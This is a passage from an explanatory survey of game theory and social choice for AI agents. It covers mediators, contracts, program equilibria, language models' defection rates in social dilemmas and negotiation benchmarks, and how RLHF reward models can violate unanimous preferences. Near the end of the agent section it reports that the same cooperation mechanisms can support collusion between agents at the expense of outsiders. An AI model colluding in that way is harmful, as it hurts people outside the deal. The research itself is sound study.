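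The number β measures how harmful overload is. With five agents, a capacity of 20 and β = 1.6, an agent that demands one more unit during an overload gains 1 and loses only 0.32, while the other four lose 1.28 in total. Every agent therefore keeps asking for more. If all five demand 10, each ends up with 0.4, but if they demanded 4 each, they would each get 4.

Suppose each agent puts a weight λ on the group's average reward and 1 − λ on its own. In an overload, one more unit then changes its objective by

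(1 − λ)(1 − β/n) + λ(1 − β)/n.

This stops being positive once λ reaches (n − β)/(n − 1), which is 0.85 in the example. If β is 3, the threshold falls to 0.5, because overload hurts each agent more directly.

With 100 agents and β = 1.6, the threshold for λ is above 0.99, but an agent at that threshold still values another agent's reward at only about 62% of its own. With five agents, the figure at the threshold is 53%. These percentages are lower than λ because λ multiplies an average over all agents, in which each of 100 agents counts for only one hundredth.

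Mumcu and Yilmaz tested the formula on five small language models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma, over 20 rounds. Overload fell sharply as λ approached 0.85. With one of the models and β = 3, it ended at about 0.5, as predicted. But the models only suggested demands, and a formula scored them using λ and picked one. The experiment therefore mainly confirms that the formula works with imperfect suggestions. It doesn't show that a model would weigh other agents' interests by itself.

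### Agents with several objectives

An agent may also have several goals. Lin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives*, describe controllers for the traffic lights at two neighbouring junctions. Each controller has two objectives, to move many cars and to treat its queues fairly. A Pareto-Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent, acting alone, can improve on one of its objectives without doing worse on another.

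Lin and colleagues prove that these are exactly the Nash equilibria that arise when each agent maximises some weighted sum of its own objectives, with all weights positive. This is because, with the other agents' strategies fixed, the results one agent can reach form a convex set with flat sides, where every efficient point maximises such a sum. Allowing zero weights gives the weak version, which rules out only changes that improve all of an agent's objectives at once.

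The name "Pareto-Nash equilibrium" can mislead, because "Pareto" refers to one agent's objectives and not to the group. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is a Pareto-Nash equilibrium when each player has a single objective, and it remains one even if both players count both payoffs as objectives. A player who stops defecting changes the payoffs from (1, 1) to (0, 5) or (5, 0), which is worse on one objective. All four outcomes are then Pareto-Nash equilibria, each for different weights on the two payoffs.

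Mannion and Rădulescu, in *Comparing utility-based and Pareto-based solution sets in multi-objective normal form games*, studied a game in which both players receive the same pair of scores but weigh them differently. At least one equilibrium was always efficient with respect to the two scores when the players used weighted sums, but some weights left only inefficient equilibria when they used weighted geometric averages. The study searched a grid of strategies in one small game, so it shows that efficiency can depend on how players combine the scores, but not how often it does.

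### Mediators and contracts

Some remedies give agents new options without changing their goals. A mediator is a third party that publishes a plan and acts for anyone who delegates to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, it could promise to cooperate for both players if both delegate and to defect for a player who delegates alone. A player then never does worse by delegating. If the other player delegates, a player gets 3 by delegating too and 1 by refusing and defecting. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, because delegating doesn't help against a player who refuses and defects.

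If the players' utility is money, a contract can also change their payoffs. Suppose they agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay the cooperator 2.5. Each then gets 2.5 when only one of them defects, so cooperating is better whatever the other does. Both must sign the contract first, and nothing forces them to.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers these devices in one theorem. For any Nash equilibrium of any game, and any outcome that is better for everyone, mediation and contracts can each make the payoffs of the better outcome an equilibrium result. If players are likely enough to play again, so can repetition, and so can a reputation system that records whom each player dealt with and how those others had behaved. In the proof, everyone follows the better plan under the same threat as before, that any deviation returns them to the original equilibrium.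 The theorem shows that a good equilibrium exists but does not rule out bad ones.

Principals may also need help earlier, when they choose which AI agents will act for them. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz give an example in which two parties choose between expensive and cheap models for a contract negotiation, and the second party can also add a tool for looking up market prices.

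| Choice of models | Player 1 | Player 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cheap, with the tool (the equilibrium) | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
| Both expensive, without the tool | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |
| Both cheap, without the tool | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |

The equilibrium is inefficient, since both players would prefer expensive models without the tool. If the platform bans the tool, both choose cheap models and total welfare rises to 8.47. But the ban leaves player 2 slightly worse off, so it isn't a Pareto improvement. A mediator that aims at total welfare would favor the ban, but one that seeks unanimous consent would not.

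Madmon and Tennenholtz also use data from bargaining between 13 language models, all now old. Without a mediator, the only equilibrium had a total welfare of 0.073. Limiting both sides to Google's Gemini models raised welfare by 11%, but only after the researchers also excluded one older Gemini model. With that model available, there was a second equilibrium, worse than the unrestricted one. Vouchers that paid out only when both sides followed a recommendation raised welfare by 30%, at a cost of about 10% of the original welfare.

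### Commitment through readable code

Software can make commitments that people cannot, because one program can read another's code before acting. In a program equilibrium, which Moshe Tennenholtz defined in 2004, each player submits a program that receives the other's code as input, and neither player can gain by submitting a different one. The simplest example for the prisoner's dilemma is a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, they cooperate. A player who switches to a different program gets at most 1, because the other player's program then defects.

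This program is fragile, because two programs that behave identically will defect against each other if one contains an extra space. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) recounts how a public tournament in 2013 let programs analyse each other's code. The analysis failed so often that the most successful entries did not use it. The organisers of the next tournament instead gave programs a safe way to simulate their opponents.

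Programs can also reason about each other's choices. One kind defects unless it finds a proof that the other will cooperate with it. Two such programs cooperate, provided they can search through long enough proofs. The argument uses Martin Löb's theorem: if one can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then one can prove the statement. If there were a proof that both programs cooperate, each would find it and cooperate, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. By the same reasoning, two programs that cooperate unless they find a proof that the other will defect both end up defecting, although their rule seems more cooperative.

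*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) checks such arguments in the proof-checking language Lean for every pairing of eight programs, using proofs written by hand or by an AI agent. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models played repeated games by submitting Python code and learned to analyse their opponents' code and adapt to it. Bad equilibria remain even when players can read each other's code, because if both submit programs that always defect, neither has a reason to change.

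Another use of commitment, which Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer call a safe Pareto improvement, avoids having to choose among equilibria. Suppose two principals delegate a dispute to AI agents, and each principal would lose 10 if the agents clashed. The principals can't predict how the agents will bargain, but they could instruct them to bargain exactly as they otherwise would and replace any clash with a milder one in which each side loses 2. Nothing changes if the agents would have reached a deal, and each principal loses 8 less if they would have clashed. The instruction is therefore safe for both principals, however likely a clash is.

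The improvement depends on the agents bargaining as they did before. If they took into account that clashes do less harm, they might make bolder demands and clash more often, and clashes five times as frequent would cancel the gain. The outcome may also fall short of the Pareto frontier, because even a mild clash is wasteful. However, principals can agree to the improvement without first agreeing on who should get what.

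### Language models in social dilemmas

Tewolde and colleagues tested six language models with and without these remedies. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. They played a prisoner's dilemma, a traveller's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, and a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and ran every combination of models three times, for more than 50,000 decisions in total.

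The scores below range from 0%, when everyone defects, to 100%, when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn the most.

| Rule added to the game | Average score | Score after users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, showing a partner's past actions | 32% | not measured |
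| Reputation, also showing whom the partner faced | 23% | not measured |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Without any added rule, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time. Earlier studies had found that reasoning models cooperate less than others, but here the models without reasoning defected too. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games, and the simulated users abandoned it because its payoffs were so low. Competition between models therefore made a bad result slightly worse when the game rewarded defection, but led to a nearly perfect result when the rules rewarded cooperation.

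The theorem guarantees a cooperative equilibrium for all four kinds of remedy, so it can't explain why some worked much better than others. In repeated games, the chance of another round was 80%, well above the 50% needed to sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, yet the average score was only 59%. Reputation, which is meant to reward cooperation, did worst. Models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history.

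With mediators and contracts, the models also had to write proposals and vote on them. In most settings, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70% to 90% of the time, and the group often needed only one good proposal.

Individual models' scores under contracts varied widely around the average. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 114%, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 56% and GPT-4o 45%. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in these games. Contracts can therefore produce a high total while heavily favouring some principals over others.

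The models also struggled in a stag hunt, where agents can reach the efficient outcome without sacrificing any of their own payoff. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o often missed the better equilibrium, and contracts did not solve the problem for GPT-4o or Qwen.

### Negotiating over more than the price

Negotiations test whether agents can find joint gains that nobody has listed for them. In *From Chats to Markets*, a buyer and a seller negotiate a price along with terms such as delivery time or the length of a lease. The price only divides the gains, so the agents can increase the total only by discovering which terms matter more to which side. For example, a seller who can ship quickly at little cost should offer fast delivery at a higher price to a buyer who values it.

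Only 0.6% to 8.2% of the negotiations ran out of time, depending on the model, but the deals captured just 57% to 67% of the highest possible joint surplus. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best and an open model, InternVL3-38B, did worst. An overall score that rewards large, even and quick gains fell from 36.4 to 30.7 out of 100 when markets had more buyers or sellers. Agents built on a Qwen model did worse without a step in which they wrote down what the other side might want, especially in the larger markets.

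Judging agents by the share of the possible surplus they capture can be too strict when information is private, as the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem shows. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) therefore compares language models in supply-chain negotiations with an equilibrium between rational bargainers who have the same limited information. It also penalizes delay, so a good deal reached late can score below an average one reached early.

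Agents that behave very differently can also reach similar totals. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people, language models and agents that calculate probabilities by Bayes' rule in the same trading game. The Bayesian agents pushed for as much surplus as possible and rejected many offers. People made concessions to be fair, while the language models bargained cautiously and accepted most offers. An agent that accepts almost any offer may look efficient in such a game but be easy to exploit elsewhere.

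### From games to deployed agents

These experiments are better evidence of how rules compare than of how deployed agents will behave. The same models cooperated far more with contracts than without them, so the rules must have made the difference, at least for those models. But the researchers chose games that reward defection and told the models to care only about their own points, so a model that defected was following its instructions. A deployed assistant usually has broader instructions, and its developer may have trained it to consider other people. The 7% score without any rule therefore doesn't mean that deployed agents will waste 93% of what they could gain together.

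Real tasks may be easier or harder than the games. Deployed agents can often talk, check facts and ask their principals, but they aren't given a table of payoffs. The models in *CoopEval* did best in the prisoner's dilemma, perhaps because they had seen many discussions of it in training. Developers have released much stronger models since these experiments, and more skill could help agents find joint gains or exploit weaker partners.

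A developer who wants to know how an agent will do in a particular market would have to test it there, with the principals' actual preferences and the agents it is likely to meet. The developer would also have to account for effects on people outside the negotiation because, as Tewolde and colleagues warn, the same mechanisms can support collusion.

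## Do current methods for aligning AI to many people respect unanimous preferences?

Unlike the agents in the negotiation experiments, which each served one party, a general-purpose assistant serves many people at once. Its developer settles many of their disagreements during training, often without explicitly deciding how.

### How training pools people's choices

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.

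1. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one.
2. The developer fits a reward model, which gives each response y a score r(y). The usual version, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that people prefer y to z with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))). Fitting finds the scores that make the recorded choices most likely.
3. The developer trains the language model to produce responses with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

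Step 2 ignores who made each choice. If 60% of people prefer one response, the scores are the same as if a single person chose it 60% of the time, so disagreement between people looks like one person's inconsistency.

Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Average share of people who prefer it to a rival | Fitted score | Majority contests won |
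|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0 | 2 |
| B | 70% | 0.31 | 1 |
| C | 20% | −1.24 | 0 |

The fitted scores put B first, although a majority prefers A. At the best fit, each response's average predicted win rate equals its actual one, so the scores follow the order of the first column. This ranking matches a voting rule called the Borda count, which favours responses that most people find acceptable over ones that a narrow majority loves. Many developers first replace the individual choices on each pair with the majority's choice. The scores then rank responses by the number of majority contests they win, which is called Copeland's rule and puts A first.

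Neither rule overrides a unanimous preference if every response can have its own score. Everyone here prefers B to C, so anyone who prefers C to A also prefers B to A, and B must have a higher average than C.

Step 3 can magnify small differences in score. In the idealised case, training multiplies each response's original probability by e^(βr) and rescales the results, where β measures how strongly training favours high scores. The gap of 0.31 between B and A multiplies B's probability relative to A's by about 1.4 when β is 1, and by more than 20 when β is 10. If the reward model gives the higher score to the response that everybody likes less, training moves the assistant towards that response.

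### How a unanimous preference can lose

In practice, a reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared, so it calculates scores from features of the text. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied the simplest case, a linear reward, which multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds up the results. They proved that standard methods for fitting such a reward can score a response above one that everybody prefers to it.

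The following example shows how this can happen. Two groups of people care about the number of jokes and the number of examples in a response. The developer has collected comparisons between responses that differ by one joke, and an equal number between responses that differ by one example.

| | One more joke | One more example | Two fewer jokes and one more example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1's utility (two thirds of people) | +1 | +3 | +1 |
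| Group 2's utility (one third of people) | −3 | −1 | +5 |
| Fitted reward | +0.69 | +0.69 | −0.69 |
| Sum of utilities, weighted by group size | −0.33 | +1.67 | +2.33 |

Two thirds of people choose the extra joke and two thirds choose the extra example, so the fitted reward model gives both features the same reward. Everyone would prefer the swap in the last column, but the reward model predicts that only a third of people would. The comparison data show which option each group preferred, but not how strongly. Any sum of the groups' utilities with positive weights would favor the swap, because every group gains from it.

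Collecting direct comparisons of the swap helps if there are enough of them. With two for every hundred comparisons of each of the other kinds, the reward for the swap is still −0.42. It becomes positive only at about seven per hundred.

Ge and colleagues' theorem is stronger than this example because it holds even when every person ranks every response in the data. Their construction has three responses that are far apart and a near-copy of each. People disagree about all the comparisons between distant responses, but everyone prefers one of the near-copies to its original. Those two responses differ so little that ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the total error, so the disputed comparisons mainly determine the fit. The theorem covers the Bradley–Terry model and a broad class of similar methods. Replacing individual choices with majority choices doesn't solve the problem, since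 Ge and colleagues also prove that no linear ranking rule based only on majority preferences can always respect unanimity.

### What later work has added

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the failure can still occur with two more flexible kinds of reward model: polynomials of any fixed degree, and small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded parameters. Their examples use more responses as the model becomes more flexible. For a polynomial of degree 10, the construction uses 112 responses, and the voters agree about only one pair. The result rules out a general guarantee but does not show how often a large reward model fails on ordinary data.

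Hollender and Kraiczy attribute the failure to a limit on the size of the reward's parameters. When people disagree about a comparison, a large score difference in either direction adds to the error, so disagreement keeps the parameters small. Within that limit, common comparisons and those between very different responses have the most influence on the fit. This suggests changing the data instead of the model. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, under suitable assumptions, a linear reward respects unanimity even on new comparisons if the training comparisons cover every direction in feature space evenly and all have the same length. Real datasets are unlikely to be so regular, but developers can choose which responses people compare.

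Ge and colleagues propose a different remedy, which ranks responses from the top down. Each place goes to the response that beats the most others in pairwise majority votes, among those that a linear reward can put there without violating a unanimous preference. This always works if a linear reward can represent each person's own ranking.

A linear reward cannot always respect unanimous preferences. Suppose three responses differ in only one feature, with values 0, 1 and 2, and everybody likes the middle one best. A linear reward can rank them only in ascending or descending order, so it must violate a unanimous preference. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) measure how serious such a conflict is by letting each response's score depart from the linear formula and calculating the smallest total adjustment that satisfies every unanimous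 preference and as many majority preferences as their method can keep.

New responses have no such adjustments, so a developer can deploy only the linear part of the model. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore also train the linear part to produce fewer violations. On a dataset that records individual annotators' choices, it produced 16% fewer violations than an ordinary linear Bradley–Terry model. That figure counts violations of unanimous and majority preferences together, so it does not show how many unanimous preferences either model violated.

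Large groups are rarely unanimous, as the example of random rankings showed, so Hollender and Kraiczy think the requirement matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles. Halpern and colleagues value it mainly as a minimum standard, because every standard voting rule meets it when scores are unrestricted. They add that the linear case is a simplification, since many developers train the features along with the reward.

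### Gains that no single comparison reveals

An assistant can respect unanimous preferences in every comparison and still leave everyone worse off than necessary. Suppose an assistant answers 100 prompts where it can add a joke and 100 where it can add an example. The table compares three ways of deciding what to add against one that tosses a coin for each prompt.

| How the assistant answers | Jokes | Examples | Gain for group 1 | Gain for group 2 |
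|---|---|---|---|---|
| As often as people chose each option | 67 | 67 | 67 | −67 |
| Always with the higher fitted reward | 100 | 100 | 200 | −200 |
| With the highest weighted sum of utilities | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The first assistant is inefficient because both groups would do better with the third. This can't be seen from any single prompt, since the groups disagree about every joke and every example. They gain by trading across prompts. Group 1 gives up jokes, which it likes only a little, and group 2 accepts examples, which it dislikes only a little. The second assistant is efficient on these prompts because group 1 gets everything it wants, but it would still choose wrongly on any prompt where the swap was an option.

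*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of calculation into a general method. It defines a model's impact as the amount of each feature the model delivers compared with random choice, averaged over the prompts it will face. The third assistant's impact, totalled over the 200 prompts, is 50 fewer jokes and 50 more examples. If each person's utility is linear in the features, their gain is the sum over all features of the impact on each feature times how much they value it.

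The possible impacts form a convex set, which in this example is a square. Aligning a model with many people then means maximising a linear function over this set, which standard methods can do. Linear utilities can still capture some nonlinear preferences, because one can add features such as the square of the number of jokes. But poor features give poor results, and the method also assumes that the developer knows roughly which prompts the model will face.

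### Protocols derived from impacts

Wojtowicz and colleagues use the method to compare several ways of combining preferences. In a random dictatorship, the model answers as one randomly chosen person would want. This again rewards honesty, and if everyone prefers the same response to a prompt, the model gives that response. In the example, however, a random dictatorship produces the inefficient outcome in the first row of the table. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that in the worst case it can lose almost all achievable total welfare.

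If the training prompts match the prompts the model will face, ordinary RLHF with a linear model and pooled choices gives each person the same expected utility as letting a randomly chosen annotator answer each prompt. The two can still answer individual prompts differently. For example, when there are two swap comparisons for every hundred of each other kind, a random annotator would always make the swap, but the trained model makes it only 40% of the time. The model also adds slightly fewer jokes and slightly more examples elsewhere, which offsets the missed swaps. So even when the model misranks a pair that everyone ranks the same way, no one is worse off overall than with a random annotator, although both methods are inefficient.

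Population-proportional alignment aims for a model whose answers reflect each view in proportion to its support. One simple method is random dictatorship, which gives everyone an equal chance of deciding the answer. Halpern and colleagues describe another, in which the developer fits several reward models whose combined choices match the population's, and the system uses one at random. Both methods stop a majority from deciding every answer, but proportionality does not guarantee efficiency, as the first row of the table shows.

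A developer can also maximise a weighted sum while guaranteeing each person a minimum. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this gives the same solution as adding weight to the people who would otherwise fall below their minimum. To help the worst-off person as much as possible, the developer sets everyone's minimum at the highest level that all can reach at once. Several outcomes may meet this minimum, so the developer then chooses one that maximises a sum with positive weights for everyone, which makes the result Pareto efficient.

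In the example, the total, the product of the two groups' gains and the gain of the worse-off group are all highest with no jokes and 100 examples. In other cases, these criteria can rank options differently. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the rest 1. The totals are equal, but the product and the worst-off person's utility are both higher for the first response. If each annotator compares only one pair, the data look the same whether everyone is indifferent or people are evenly split between strong opposing views. Under some assumptions about the population, two comparisons per person are enough to optimise any of these objectives.

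### Results on four kinds of decision

Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the method to choices about which patient should get a kidney, which organisation should receive donated food, which of two language-model responses is better, and whom to save in trolley problems. They estimated each participant's utilities from that person's choices, then compared a random dictatorship with the policy that maximised total utility.

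| Decision | New choices predicted by linear utilities | Average majority margin | Total utility lost by random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 88% | 66 points | 16% |
| Language-model responses | 75% | 60 points | 26% |
| Food distribution | 80% | 52 points | 31% |
| Trolley problems | 60% | 41 points | 42% |

The loss was larger where people disagreed more. Among the 2,387 people who judged language-model responses, some did worse than under random choice, whether the model used RLHF, used a random dictatorship or maximized total utility. Guaranteeing each person a minimum level of welfare kept such harm within a chosen limit but lowered average welfare. Accommodating the preferences of a small number of people caused most of that decrease.

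These losses don't measure Pareto inefficiency, since some people may prefer the random dictatorship to the policy with the highest total utility. The totals also depend on how the researchers scaled each person's utilities. The Bradley–Terry model treats consistent choices as a sign of strong preferences, so a person who answers erratically gets smaller utilities and counts for less. The figures for the trolley problems are less reliable than those for kidney allocation, because linear utilities predicted new trolley choices only slightly better than chance, and adding squared terms made the predictions worse.

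### Methods that skip the single score

Nash learning from human feedback looks for a way of answering that people prefer at least half the time to any alternative, instead of giving each response a fixed score. For a fixed list of responses, the solution is a lottery over them, which never includes a response that everyone ranks below another. If it did, moving that response's probability to the better one would produce a lottery that people prefer to the original more than half the time. A neural network trained this way only approximates the solution, so the guarantee may not hold for it.

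Halpern and colleagues also report how much average utility each method can lose when it learns only from people's choices. Let η measure how reliably those choices follow people's utilities. When η is large, the best achievable average utility is, in the worst case, about η/2 times what Nash learning delivers, and no method that uses one comparison per person can guarantee a smaller ratio. For RLHF without the penalty for drifting, the worst-case ratio is at least about η and may grow as fast as η². These worst-case results do not show that Nash learning does better on typical data.

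### What a weighted sum of rewards can reach

Developers can also train a separate reward model for each group or principle and add the scores with fixed positive weights. If everyone prefers one option to another and every model ranks the two correctly, the weighted sum does too. This would fix the case with jokes and examples, provided that each group's reward reflected how strongly it cared about each feature. It cannot correct a mistake that all the models share.

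A language model can randomise between responses. If it can learn any mixture of them, the average rewards it can achieve form a convex set, so every efficient combination of average rewards maximises some weighted sum. But as in the cake example, fixed weights give little control over which combination results where the frontier is flat, and an average can hide large differences between individual answers.

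The penalty for drifting from the original model can also keep training from reaching the Pareto frontier. Suppose three responses score (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1.5, 1.5) on two rewards, and the original model gives each the same probability. With a weight of 0.5 on each reward and β = 1, training raises the first two responses to 38% each and lowers the third to 23%. The average on each reward is then 1.88, compared with 2 from tossing a coin between the first two. At β = 10, which makes the penalty relatively weaker, the average is above 1.99. The shortfall is inefficient by the two rewards alone, though it is not a mistake if the developer also values staying close to the original model.

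### What would settle whether these failures matter

The theorems show that unanimity failures are possible, but not that they occur often in deployed models. To find out how common they are, a developer could ask a small panel, drawn from groups known to disagree, to judge pairs of responses that the reward model has not seen.

Each panellist should judge every pair twice. In the kidney study, people changed their answer to 6.9% of repeated questions. If those changes were random slips, each answer had about a 3.6% chance of misstating the person's preference, and five people who shared a preference would all report it 83% of the time. Five indifferent people would agree by chance on one pair in 16, but all ten of their answers across two rounds would match on only one pair in 512.

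The developer could then count how often the reward model scores the unanimous loser higher, and check whether training makes the assistant more likely to produce it. The developer could also test a reward model built from separate estimates of each person's utilities on the same pairs. If that model made far fewer of these mistakes, pooling would be the likely cause, but if both made them equally often, the features or the amount of data would be more likely.

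Testing pairs would still miss the gains from trading across prompts. To measure those gains, panellists would have to use two assistants on many prompts and say which they would rather keep. If everyone chose an assistant trained on a weighted sum of individual utilities over one trained on pooled choices, that would be direct evidence that the second was Pareto inefficient. If panellists disagreed, the developer would have to decide whose preferences should count for more, which a test of efficiency cannot determine.
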